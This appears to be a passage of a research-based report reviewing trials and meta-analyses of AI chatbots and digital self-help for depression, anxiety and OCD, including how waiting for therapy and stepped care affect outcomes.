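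Software can also detect decline, since this takes a questionnaire and some arithmetic. It could ask for a PHQ-9 every fortnight and flag a rise of 6 points, or treat a user's silence as a possible warning sign. *Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Routine Care for Adults* found that even for human-run services, fewer than half of the studies of ordinary care reported a deterioration rate. The average of the rates it could pool was 2.9%.

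Responding to a decline is harder than detecting it. *The Evaluation of the GET.ON Nationwide Web-Only Treatment Service* found that 3.8% of participants in GET.ON, a German online treatment service, got worse. The service's protocol refers such people to more intensive care. A chatbot from an app store can detect the same decline, but it has no such care to refer people to.

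## What trials of AI support have shown

The iCBT trials tested fixed lessons. Trials of conversational AI are newer and mostly shorter, and in many of them staff screened participants, reminded them to take part or read what the chatbot wrote. Someone who downloads a chatbot on their own usually gets none of this. If a chatbot works while researchers read every exchange, their reading may be part of the reason, so we need to know what the staff did before applying a trial's result to unsupervised use.

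### Therabot

The best-known trial, published in 2025, tested Therabot. It lasted a month and had 210 participants, according to *The Digital Mirror*. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) describes them as adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a raised risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms fell more among people who used Therabot than among those on a waiting list. Users also formed an alliance with Therabot (a sense of bond and shared goals) comparable to that with a human therapist, according to *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*.

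A waiting list is an easy control to beat because people on it know they are getting nothing and may put off helping themselves until their turn comes. Therabot's advantage would probably shrink if researchers compared it with usual care, as unguided iCBT's did.

According to Fortune, a human also monitored every interaction. Someone who reads every exchange can correct bad advice or phone a user who mentions suicide, so the user gets human help as well as a chatbot. Monitoring also lets researchers enrol people they could not responsibly leave alone with new software. The trial is therefore good evidence that a generative chatbot can help people with clinical symptoms while staff monitor them, but it did not test how the same people would do without monitoring.

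### AI feedback in a Swedish trial

Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, tested whether a language model could do a narrower task, replying to participants' homework in a nine-week iCBT programme. The programme teaches people about social anxiety and has them test their fears and face situations they avoid. In its guided form, participants submit homework about once a week and a therapist writes back.

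The researchers also wanted to separate the quality of the replies from people's feelings about AI. Beliefs can matter a lot in social anxiety. In an earlier drug study they cite, patients who took an antidepressant but thought it was a placebo responded less than a third as often as those who knew what they were taking. So among the people who got feedback, the researchers misled half about who had written it. All participants had agreed beforehand that they might be misled.

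| People | Who wrote the feedback | What participants were told |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | AI | AI |
| 45 | Therapist | Therapist |
| 44 | AI | Therapist |
| 43 | Therapist | AI |
| 44 | Nobody (unguided programme) | – |
| 43 | Nobody (waiting list) | – |

The 13 therapists were mostly psychology students in their last term of clinical training. The main outcome was the score on the Social Phobia Inventory, which runs from 0 to 68. Participants scored about 40 at the start.

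| Comparison after nine weeks | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against therapist feedback | 1.2 worse | 3.6 better to 5.9 worse |
| Any feedback against the unguided programme | 1.0 worse | 4.7 better to 6.6 worse |
| Any version of the programme against the waiting list | 13.6 better | 9.3 to 18.0 better |

The programme clearly beat waiting, by 1.23 standard deviations. The other two comparisons are much less certain.

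The researchers designed the comparison of AI with therapists to test for non-inferiority, meaning that a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the existing one. They set the limit at 0.3 standard deviations, or 3.3 points. The whole confidence interval had to lie below that limit, but it extended to 5.9 points, so they did not establish non-inferiority. They did not show that AI was worse either. In a separate Bayesian analysis, they estimated a probability of about 79% that the true difference is within 3.3 points in either direction, about 17% that AI is worse by more than that, and about 4% that it is better by more than that.

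Hlynsson and colleagues planned for 480 participants, but the trial stopped early with 263. At that size it had only a 50–60% chance of passing the non-inferiority test, so a larger trial might have given a conclusive result.

#### Did feedback help at all?

People who got no feedback did about as well as those who got it. If a therapist's feedback adds nothing to this programme, AI feedback can match it without helping. Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is serious for anyone citing the trial as proof that AI can replace a guide.

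The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from feedback. Only 20 of the 44 people in the unguided group gave a final score, and those who did may have been the ones doing well. The confidence interval includes a benefit of up to 4.7 points, or 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than the average benefit of guidance in the iCBT trials for depression.

Missing scores also affect the comparison with the waiting list. Final scores were available for 96 of the 176 people who had feedback (about 55%) and 37 of the 43 on the waiting list (86%). If people who gave up the programme did so because it wasn't helping, the true advantage over waiting is smaller than 13.6 points, though this bias would have to be very large to account for the whole difference.

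English guidance is to refer people with social anxiety straight to a therapist. Results from twenty people are not enough to reconsider that, but a larger trial with the same result and fewer missing scores would be a reason to do so.

Two other facts affect how much confidence readers can have in the trial. The researchers registered it in April 2026, eight months after recruitment began, so readers can't use the registry to confirm that they decided on the analysis in advance. Carlbring has received honoraria from OpenAI, whose models wrote the AI feedback.

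#### What people believed

Before the trial, 74% of the people screened rated the treatment as more credible with human feedback than with AI feedback. Yet neither who wrote the feedback nor who participants were told wrote it had a detectable effect on symptoms or on their sense of alliance. The deception only partly worked. At the end, participants rated their feedback from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human). The average was 47 among those told it was human and 27 among those told it was AI.

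This suggests that when a service offers AI support, scepticism may not worsen outcomes for people who try it. The finding cannot be extended to people who would refuse to try it, because they were unlikely to volunteer for a trial whose advertising mentioned AI.

#### The psychologist who changed nothing

A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it went out and altered none of them, so any benefit participants got from the words did not depend on human editing. This is evidence in favour of unsupervised AI, at least for weekly comments on homework from a structured programme.

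It is weaker evidence about safety. When something has not happened in *n* attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If all 88 people in the AI groups had received nine messages each, for a total of 792, up to about one message in 264 could still need correcting. Many participants dropped out, so the real number of messages was lower and the possible error rate higher. Even one error in 264 might be tolerable for clumsy sentences, but not for encouragement to stop taking medication.

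The conditions were also favourable. The researchers had excluded people with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide, and the model saw only homework answers, so it never had to respond to someone who wanted to talk in the middle of the night. Even in this group, 11 participants reported suicidal thoughts on the end-of-trial questionnaire about negative effects. A reviewer who reads people's homework might notice such thoughts and act on them without editing the AI's reply, so counting edits understates the reviewer's role.

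We also can't tell how carefully a reviewer reads after approving several hundred drafts in a row. A future trial could mix in deliberately flawed drafts and count how many the reviewer catches.

The Swedish arrangement is currently human care with AI help. Therapists on such programmes spend about 20 minutes a week on feedback for each patient, and approving a finished draft probably takes much less. A service could use the time saved to guide more patients while still having someone read what each patient writes.

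### Trials with less supervision

In other trials, the chatbot worked without a reviewer. Hlynsson and colleagues cite two smartphone treatments for social anxiety that AI delivered by itself. Symptoms fell moderately in both. Trials for depression and general anxiety allow a better comparison with other kinds of self-help.

#### Limbic Care against a workbook

Limbic makes the intake tool that NICE permits in England and a therapy chatbot called Limbic Care. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared the chatbot with a digital workbook that had the same CBT lessons and exercises. Some of the researchers were Limbic staff. They recruited 540 American adults who were not in therapy and had symptoms of depression or anxiety near or above the threshold for caseness.

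| Over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Average times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Average time spent | 61 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Average fall in PHQ-9 | 2.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Average fall in GAD-7 | 2.5 points | 3.1 points |

People used the chatbot nearly four times as long but improved no more. This result is fairly credible because the company had expected better and the authors had an interest in a good outcome. It also means that the usage figures chatbot companies publish are a poor guide to whether users are getting better.

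The trial had no untreated group, so both groups might have improved just as much without treatment. McFadyen and colleagues think the materials did help, because in both groups the people who used them longer improved faster. But people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep using the materials. The same objection applies to their finding that anxiety fell more among users who chose the app's "guided sessions", in which the chatbot explores a problem and then suggests an exercise.

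This study was much closer to unsupervised use than the Therabot trial, but staff were still involved. Participants were paid to fill in a PHQ-9 and GAD-7 every week, and clinical researchers read their reports of adverse events weekly in case anyone needed crisis support. Nobody did, but the researchers had excluded people who said they were at risk of harming themselves. About 37% of chatbot users and 38% of workbook users reported an adverse event, which could be anything from an injury to a family argument.

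#### ChatMind against ChatGPT

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot called ChatMind with ChatGPT, the most likely alternative for many users. ChatMind is based on solution-focused therapy, in which the therapist helps the client find a small step that would improve matters. Of 147 adults, 44 were to have nine sessions with ChatMind over three weeks and 60 were to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. The other 43 had no chatbot.

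PHQ-9 scores improved by 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than with no chatbot. Neither chatbot group clearly improved on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression scale, which also measures how much depression interferes with daily life. The two chatbots differed by 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's. One chatbot could therefore be better than the other by nearly as much as either was better than no chatbot, so the trial was too small to show that they are equally good.

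More users also stayed to the end of the nine sessions with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%), though ChatMind users needed a promotional code to get access. More than a third of all participants didn't complete the final questionnaire.

No clinician took part in the sessions. ChatMind automatically detected mentions of self-harm and directed users to helplines, while the ChatGPT group relied on OpenAI's built-in safeguards. The researchers emailed participants reminders twice a week, which an ordinary user would not get. They also recruited partly through VOS, a wellbeing app with the same parent company as ChatMind, so many participants probably already liked this kind of product.

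#### A year with a maternal health chatbot

The longest trial, reported in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026), found no benefit. It enrolled 400 people from ethnic minorities across the United States who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got access to a generative AI chatbot for maternal health, and half got a children's book every month. After a year, the chatbot group scored 0.2 points lower than the book group on the PHQ-9 (95% confidence interval 1.1 lower to 0.6 higher) and 0.1 points higher on the GAD-7 (0.8 lower to 1.0 higher).

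These intervals are narrow enough to rule out an average benefit of much more than one point. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) also reports no difference in the share of people with moderate to severe symptoms. But the researchers chose people because they were expecting or caring for a baby, not because they were depressed, so many probably had little room to improve. The chatbot also covered maternal health in general. The trial is therefore a poor test of whether a chatbot that provides CBT helps depressed people. It is a better test of whether giving a whole population a helpful chatbot improves its average mental health.

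Parents who used the chatbot more had higher anxiety scores. The trial can't show whether anxious parents asked more questions or the answers increased their worry, as happens with repeated reassurance.

*Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, a 2023 pilot with almost the same design, shows how easily a chatbot trial can include human support. When Rosie detected a possible emergency, it sent hotline information, and a clinical social worker contacted the woman within 24 hours. The pilot therefore tested a different service from the app alone.

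#### Against group therapy

One trial's result was much more favourable to AI. Researchers assigned university students with psychological distress to a conversational AI platform, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety was lower with the AI platform than with group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026).

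Group therapy is a much harder control to beat than a waiting list. But a group meets at set times, and students who dread speaking in front of others may get less from it. The result suggests that AI could compete with some forms of low-intensity help for students. It doesn't show how AI compares with a course of one-to-one therapy for patients at step 3.

### Why the pooled results differ

Single trials of this size can easily mislead, so it helps to combine their results. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a new meta-analysis, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, of 20 randomised trials of generative AI. The meta-analysis found an average benefit of 0.21 standard deviations for depression (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41), or about 1.3 points on the PHQ-9. The average benefit for anxiety was 0.14 standard deviations,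 with a confidence interval that included zero.

Even the result for depression is uncertain. The usual calculation treats the amount of variation between trials as known exactly. When the reviewers allowed for uncertainty in that amount, the interval widened, ranging from a benefit of 0.46 to a harm of 0.04. They rated 14 of the 20 trials at high risk of bias and only two at low risk. Few trials followed people beyond three months, and few reported much about safety.

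Other reviews have found larger effects. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 trials of chatbots that generate at least some of their replies. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials of CBT chatbots. In eight of them, the chatbot chose from prepared replies. An older review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health*, covered studies up to May 2023.

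| Review | Trials | Benefit for depression | Benefit for anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies up to May 2023 | 15 | 0.64 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 0.30 for all symptoms together | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| New review described by Yesil | 20 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The reviews differ in what they compared the chatbots with, so the better results for older chatbots in the table don't show that they worked better than those built on language models.

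A chatbot's effect size shrinks when the control group does better. If ten trials against waiting lists average 0.4 and ten against workbooks or other chatbots average zero, pooling all 20 gives 0.2, which matches neither set of trials. Zhang and colleagues excluded trials in which the control group also used a chatbot, while the new review included comparisons with other conversational programs.

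*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials in students, analyzed the two kinds of control separately. Chatbots reduced both depression and anxiety compared with no treatment or very light help, with effect sizes of about 0.4, but had no reliable benefit for depression compared with another conversational program. Each estimate comes from two to four comparisons, but the individual trials show the same pattern. ChatMind outperformed no treatment but not ChatGPT, and Limbic Care did not outperform a workbook.

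The reviews also pool very different uses of AI. Zhang and colleagues' 14 trials include one in which learners at a Chinese language school practised spoken English with a chatbot, and another in which doctors used ChatGPT's answers to explain knee surgery to patients. Both measured anxiety, but feeling less nervous about an operation is not the same as recovering from an anxiety disorder. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new trial could lie anywhere from 0.85 standard deviations in favour of the control to 1.67 in favour of the chatbot. The average of 0.30 is therefore little help in predicting how any particular product will do.

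None of these averages is an estimate for unsupervised AI. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether a person introduced the chatbot or guided people in using it. A researcher who silently reads every conversation does neither, so a trial like Therabot's could count as self-guided.

### How ill the participants were, and for how long anyone followed them

The trials with the least supervision mostly enrolled people who were not very ill. In the Limbic Care trial, the average PHQ-9 score at the start was about 10, which is the threshold for caseness. The ChatMind trial did not require participants to have any symptoms, and it excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. In the Swedish trial, where the main problem was social anxiety, the average PHQ-9 score was 8.8. By comparison, patients who come to NHS Talking Therapies with depression score 17.2 on average.

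Guidance adds most for people with more severe depression, but AI without staff has mainly been tried on people with less severe depression. For them, using a chatbot for a few weeks seems to help depression somewhat more than no support and about as much as a workbook. There is less evidence that it helps anxiety. Therabot's participants had clinically significant symptoms, but someone monitored every interaction. These trials provide almost no direct evidence about how well a chatbot alone works for a person who scores 17.

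Most of the trials also ended too soon to show whether gains last. Researchers collected final scores after three weeks in the ChatMind trial, six in the Limbic Care trial and nine in the Swedish trial. Of Yuan and colleagues' ten trials, two followed people for a month after the chatbot programme ended and two for three months. The benefit of a chatbot could fade within months, as the advantage of guided over unguided iCBT did, or it could grow if people keep using what they learned. The models are also changing faster than researchers can publish trial results. The ChatMind trial tested ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-4o, and even the Swedish trial used models that are now about a year old.

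### The comparison that is missing

All these trials test the chatbot as a complete treatment. Participants use it for some weeks, researchers measure their symptoms, and the trial ends. Stepped care also depends on what happens next to people who are still unwell.

To find that out for AI, researchers would have to start people on an unsupervised chatbot, measure their symptoms on a fixed date and offer a place in treatment to everyone still above the clinical threshold. They could compare this group with people who start with guided self-help and have the same right to step up. A third group would get the chatbot but have to find further help themselves, as most users do now. The main outcome would be symptoms after a year, regardless of what treatment people had received by then. Comparing the two chatbot groups would show how much the offer of further treatment helps.

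Such a trial would be large but feasible. Each group needs about 16/*d*² people for an 80% chance of showing that one group is not worse than another by more than *d* standard deviations, if the two are in fact equal. With a limit of 0.2, or 1.2 points on the PHQ-9, that is 400 people per group. If 40% don't give a final score, as in several of these trials, researchers would need to recruit about 670 per group, or 2,000 in all.

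After six weeks in the Limbic Care trial, participants in both groups said they were more likely to see a therapist in the next three months than they had said at the start. The increase was about the same with the chatbot as with the workbook, so at least in this trial, using a chatbot did not put people off stepping up to human therapy. But participants were only reporting an intention, none of them had a therapist waiting, and the trial ended before the three months began.

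## When support during a wait helps and when it delays treatment

If the wait for therapy is three months, someone who refers themselves in March and uses a chatbot in the meantime loses no time, because treatment still starts in June. If they try the chatbot first and refer themselves only in June, after finding that it hasn't helped, treatment starts in September, even if they use the same software for the same number of hours.

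Support during a wait is a *bridge* if the person keeps their place in the queue and arrives at treatment no worse than they would have been without it. It is a *delay* if the person seeks, is offered or accepts treatment later because of it, and that treatment would have helped them more. By this definition, support has not delayed treatment for a person who recovers with a chatbot and never sees a therapist, or for one who would have done no better in therapy. Support can also do harm without delaying treatment if someone keeps their place but arrives in a worse state because of it, for example if months of reassurance have strengthened their health anxiety.

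### Counting the weeks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has a 12-week queue for therapy, a course of AI support lasts 8 weeks, and 35% of users need nothing more afterwards. If everyone joins the queue when they start using the chatbot, nobody waits longer than 12 weeks, and the 35% give up their places to others. If people must finish with the chatbot before joining the queue, the other 65% wait 8 + 12 = 20 weeks. The average extra wait across all users is 0.65 × 8 = 5.2 weeks.

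More generally, the average extra wait is (1 − *r*) × *t*, where *r* is the share of users who need nothing more and *t* is the number of weeks until a review, when the others move to the next step of care.

| Share who need nothing more | Review after 4 weeks | Review after 8 weeks | Review after 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 weeks | 6.4 weeks | 12.8 weeks |
| 35% | 2.6 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
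| 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

A more effective chatbot delays fewer people, but everyone who doesn't recover still loses the full *t* weeks. An earlier review shortens the delay for each of them. Moving the review from week 8 to week 4 halves the average delay from 5.2 weeks to 2.6. A better chatbot would achieve the same reduction only if it raised the share of people who need no further treatment from 35% to 67.5%. Without a review, *t* is however long people take to give up. If that is six months, the average delay is about 17 weeks.

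An early review will add some people to the queue who are recovering slowly. If 20% of users are well by week 4 and another 15% would be well by week 8, a review at week 4 will put that 15% in the queue. If the queue is 12 weeks long, this does little harm, because they can leave it before they reach the front.

Offering people the chatbot while they wait for therapy can free as many places as asking them to try it before they join the queue, because those who recover while waiting also give up their places. For those who don't recover, trying the chatbot first would mean a longer wait for therapy unless the queue shrank from 12 weeks to 4. The case for trying it first is stronger where queues are already short. With a three-week queue, people who used the chatbot while waiting would reach a therapist before they could find out that they didn't need one.

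Joining the queue first can also delay treatment. Suppose one user in ten gives up their place at week 8 because they feel a bit better, then refers themselves again six months later. These users start therapy at week 46 instead of week 12, which alone adds 3.4 weeks to the average wait.

### What waiting costs

Huhn, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not just spontaneous remission*, followed 8,744 patients of a Swedish online clinic from self-referral to the start of treatment. Symptoms fell a little on average during the wait, but its length only weakly predicted how much. Much of the improvement therefore probably came early, for instance because contact with a clinician reassured people or because they answered the questionnaire differently the second time. If people started using a chatbot on the day they referred themselves, this early improvement would look like an effect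 of the chatbot. The study leaves out everyone who never started treatment, and they may have fared differently.

Treatment achieves far more than waiting does in the same time. *Metacognitive therapy and work-focus for patients with depression* reports a trial with people on sick leave, in which 121 started therapy at once and 115 first waited about nine weeks. Depression scores fell by 1.54 standard deviations with therapy and by 0.36 during the wait. The people who waited did not get worse on average, but waiting delayed the larger improvement they could have had from therapy.

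Being ill for longer can have lasting effects. Prudon (2025), in *Is Delayed Mental Health Treatment Detrimental to Employment?*, estimated the effect of waiting for treatment using records of everyone living in the Netherlands and differences in waiting times between municipalities. One more month of waiting lowered the probability of having a job by two percentage points, and effects on work lasted for at least eight years after treatment began. The effects were larger for people with less education or a migration background, who also waited longer. If the effect grows in proportion to the wait, the eight-week delay in the example above would lower employment by nearly four percentage points among those who had to wait.

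Symptom scores taken during a wait may not reveal the harm it does. *Worse off by waiting for treatment?* (van Dijk, Meijer and colleagues, 2023) examined the records of 715 outpatients with depression. Patients who had waited longer improved less in their first six months of treatment, although a longer wait was not associated with a worse course during the wait itself. The study can't establish that waiting caused the poorer improvement, since patients with complicated problems may wait longer for a suitable therapist. But if it did, waiting could still harm someone whose PHQ-9 score stays steady while they use a chatbot.

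Short waits with a known end seem to matter less. In *Long-term effectiveness and trajectories of change after treatment with SMART*, adolescents who waited six weeks for CBT, knowing from the beginning when it would start, were doing as well about six months after treatment as those who had started immediately. Many young people wait much longer. In *While they wait*, 375 Australians aged 13 to 17 reported an average wait of about 100 days, and longer waits went with more distress, though distress could also make people remember a wait as longer. In *The impact of waiting time on patient outcomes*, Reichert and Jacobs (2018) found that longer waits in English early psychosis services went with worse outcomes a year later, most clearly when patients had waited more than three months.

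### Digital programmes on waiting lists

Digital programmes would be worth offering to everyone in a queue if they brought some of the improvement forward, but the results so far are mostly disappointing. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Mental Health Interventions for Alleviating Depression and Anxiety*, found eight studies of people waiting for face-to-face therapy. Five reported randomised comparisons, two of them from the same trial. Only one programme, GET.ON Mood Enhancer, did better than its control condition. The trial included 136 depressed patients in Germany, and a trained psychologist sent the programme's users written feedback. At a five-month follow-up, they were still better off than people who had only waited. In three of the other four papers, the control group had a self-help book, which is harder to beat than waiting.

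A larger trial has since tested programmes with less human help. In *Evaluation of Two Web-Based Interventions (REMOTION and Res-Up!)*, Trimpop, Bielinski and colleagues (2026) recruited 421 adults from therapy waiting lists in Germany. REMOTION teaches people to manage their emotions, and Res-Up! helps them use strengths they already have. Participants got reminders and could message the research team, but had to start any conversation themselves. After 12 weeks, general symptoms had fallen about as much in the control group as in the programme groups.

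Only 13% of the REMOTION group and 24% of the Res-Up! group completed every module, and nearly two-thirds of people in the two groups did not answer the final questionnaires. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well the programmes work for people who finish them, but better evidence about what a service can expect if it emails a link to everyone on its waiting list.

Some participants started therapy before the trial ended. In the control group, 41% reported having therapy at some point, compared with 37% of the REMOTION group and 29% of the Res-Up! group. The programmes may have put some people off therapy or made them feel less need for it. Missing answers could also explain some of the difference, because the percentages are based on everyone who joined, including people who stopped answering and may have started therapy without reporting it. More answers were missing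 from the programme groups. The extra therapy in the control group could also have hidden a small benefit of the programmes.

Both programmes consist of fixed modules, and a conversational AI might hold people's attention for longer. Limbic Care held attention for longer than a workbook, but its users improved no more than the workbook users did. Support during a wait can still be useful without reducing symptoms, so researchers also need to record who starts treatment and when.

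### OCTET: fewer people started therapy

One large trial did count this, in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have intrusive thoughts, such as a fear of contamination, and perform repeated acts to relieve them, such as washing. In CBT for OCD, patients face what they fear without performing these acts, for example by touching a door handle and then not washing their hands.

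Lovell, Bower and colleagues (2017), in *Low-intensity cognitive-behaviour therapy interventions for obsessive-compulsive disorder compared to waiting list*, report the trial, known as OCTET. It included 473 adults in England who were already waiting for CBT with a therapist. Most had severe OCD, and more than half had had it for at least ten years. The researchers randomised them to one of three groups:

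- A computerised CBT programme called OCFighter, with six ten-minute phone calls.
- Guided self-help with a book, an hour-long first session and up to ten half-hour ones.
- The waiting list alone.

Psychological wellbeing practitioners provided the support in the first two groups, and everyone kept their place in the queue for a therapist. The main measure was the Yale-Brown scale, which runs from 0 to 40.

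| | Computerised CBT | Guided self-help | Waiting list alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 157 | 158 | 158 |
| Average score at the start | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.3 |
| At 3 months | 21.2 | 20.2 | 22.2 |
| At 12 months | 16.1 | 15.2 | 17.9 |
| Started therapist-led CBT within 12 months | 62% | 57% | 86% |

After adjustment for differences at the start, the guided self-help group scored 1.9 points better than the waiting-list group at three months (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.3). The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 3 points would not matter clinically. For the computerised CBT group, the difference was 0.7 points and could easily be due to chance. At 12 months, neither treatment group differed from the waiting-list group by the trial's strict statistical standard.

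The three-month comparison may underestimate the benefit, because about 40% of the waiting-list group had started seeing a therapist by then, compared with just over 20% in the other two groups. Although nobody lost their place, people who had something to do while they waited were slower to start seeing a therapist.

#### Saved or put off?

The lower uptake of therapy may mean that some people got what they needed from a lighter treatment, or made an informed choice to stop there. Their group's average outcome at 12 months was no worse, and a related study of practitioners, *Low intensity interventions for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)*, describes the two lighter treatments as better value for money.

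It may also mean that people went without a treatment they needed. Lovell and colleagues suggest that low-intensity help can give patients a sense of support and progress even when it brings no significant clinical benefit. Together with some natural improvement, this may be enough to make people feel they can do without more help. Yet average scores at 12 months were still around 16, roughly the score needed to join the trial. The number of people who had started therapy was also still rising in every group when the trial ended. With a longer follow-up, the difference between groups might have disappeared, and the apparent saving would have been only a delay in starting therapy.

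As a rough calculation, suppose therapist-led CBT lowers a person's score by 8 points more than going without it. The share of people who started it was 24 to 29 percentage points lower in the low-intensity groups than in the waiting-list group, so the low-intensity groups should have ended about 2 points worse. They ended 1.4 and 2.4 points better, and the confidence intervals exclude a result 2 points worse. Either the lighter treatments made up for the missing therapy, or the people who skipped it had less to gain, or ordinary CBT in these services lowered scores by much less than 8 points. All three possibilities count against the idea that lower uptake did serious harm on average. They don't exclude harm to a minority, and 29% of participants gave no score at 12 months.

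The computerised group in OCTET had little human help, an average of 2.3 contacts of about 13 minutes each, though the trial did not test unsupervised support. If treatment with so little human contact can reduce the uptake of therapy among people on a waiting list, a chatbot might do the same. Lovell and colleagues also point out that nobody in the trial regularly assessed progress to decide who should step up. People who stayed ill had to decide for themselves whether they still wanted a therapist.

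### A fixed date for stepping up

A Swedish trial of 152 children and teenagers with OCD used a follow-up assessment to decide who could have more treatment (Aspvall, Sampaio and colleagues, 2021, *Cost-effectiveness of Internet-Delivered vs In-Person Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*). At the start, 74 received online CBT and 78 received CBT in person, both for 16 weeks. The online families worked through 14 modules, and a therapist answered their messages and commented on their exercises. Clinicians assessed everyone three months after treatment ended, and those who had not responded could have up to 12 sessions in person.

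| | Online first | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Had not responded at the review | 34 of 74 (46%) | 23 of 77 (30%) |
| Then had in-person sessions | 29 | 16 |
| Responders six months after treatment | 68% | 68% |
| In remission six months after treatment | 49% | 60% |

Children counted as responders if they improved by at least 35% on the children's version of the Yale-Brown scale and a clinician judged them clearly better. Remission meant minimal or no symptoms. The gap in remission could be due to chance, but starting online could also have lowered the remission rate by as much as 27 percentage points. Average scores were close, at 11.6 and 10.6 points, according to HealthDay (2021), and the difference met the trial's standard for non-inferiority. Karolinska Institutet's *Online CBT effective against OCD symptoms in the young* (2021) reports that therapists spent nine hours per participant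 when treatment began online and 14 when it began in person. The time saved lowered the cost of treatment by 39%.

The children who did not respond online had to wait about seven months from the start of treatment for in-person sessions. For many of them, this was not a delay in the sense used here, because 30% of the children who started in person had not responded by the review either. The online figure was 46%, which suggests that about one child in six would have responded by then in person but not online, though the trial was too small to estimate this precisely. By the last assessment, the two groups had the same share of responders. A review at the end of the 16 weeks would have spared some children three months of waiting, but it would also have offered sessions to others who were still improving.

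Of the 34 children who had not responded to online CBT, 29 (85%) accepted the in-person sessions. A disappointing first treatment evidently doesn't have to discourage families from trying a second. But these families had a therapist throughout, and the people who found that the child was still ill also offered the next treatment. A chatbot user who doesn't improve usually has no therapist and nobody to notice the lack of progress and offer further treatment.

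### Does AI use replace seeking help?

Most people who talk to an AI about their mental health are not in a trial, and many are not waiting for treatment. The worry is that those who aren't waiting will never seek it. KFF found that 42% of users followed up with a professional, but that figure has no comparison group, and non-users would not be a fair one.

People who can't get a therapist, such as uninsured Americans, have more reason to use AI. This makes AI seem to displace therapy even when it has no effect.

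| | Easy access | Poor access | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use AI | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| – of whom see a therapist | 60 (60%) | 40 (10%) | 100 (20%) |
| People who don't use AI | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
| – of whom see a therapist | 540 (60%) | 60 (10%) | 600 (40%) |

Within each access group, AI users are exactly as likely as non-users to see a therapist, but only half as likely when the groups are combined. A survey that didn't measure access would seem to show that AI keeps people out of therapy.

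Severity can distort the comparison in the other direction, because people in great distress may be more likely both to use a chatbot and to see a therapist. AI use could then appear to lead people into treatment. Following the same people over time only partly helps. Someone who loses their health insurance in June may stop therapy and start using ChatGPT in the same month, and the records would look as if they had stopped therapy because of ChatGPT.

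In a randomised trial, access and severity should be about equal in both groups. But the Limbic Care trial measured only intentions, and the trial in which more chatbot users than controls entered care had 60 participants. A trial of people on a waiting list could use the service's own appointment records, which would avoid unanswered questionnaires. If 86% of people normally start therapy, as in OCTET, researchers would need roughly 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 76%.

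#### An easier first step in the Netherlands

The Netherlands added an easier first step to mental health care nationwide, though with nurses instead of AI. From 2008, general practices could hire nurse practitioners to offer brief talking therapy, free to the patient. By 2021, these nurses were treating over 600,000 people a year. In *(Not) Talking Through Mental Health Problems*, Prudon (2026) compared similar patients at the same practice whose chances of being referred to the nurse differed as the scheme grew.

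The reform made people who consulted their GP about their mental health about six percentage points more likely to have talking therapy. It had very little effect on how many went on to basic or specialised mental health care or took medication, even ten years later. Easy access to a lighter treatment therefore kept few people out of specialist care, and the reform did little to relieve specialist services, which had been one of its aims. It also produced no significant improvement in patients' health or employment.

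Women, people under 45, and those with more education or no migration background took up the new therapy most. Most of these groups already used more care, so the reform widened the gap between them and others. Advocates of open access to AI hope it will narrow that gap, but the Dutch result suggests that easier access is not enough to reach people who have been going without care.

The Dutch patients are only partly comparable to people using AI, because they reached the nurse through a GP, who could also refer them to a specialist. Someone who opens ChatGPT at home may never speak to anyone who can refer them.

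### When the first attempt fails

People who try a chatbot without success may give up on treatment. The psychiatrist Dyllis van Dijk, who led the study of 715 outpatients, says in Maastricht University's *Care that can't wait* that around 15% of patients drop out once treatment has begun. Many of them have been in the system for a long time or feel that earlier care let them down, and they come back later with symptoms that are harder to treat. But people whose depression is hard to treat will also have had more treatments fail, so the earlier disappointments may not be what makes their symptoms harder to treat.

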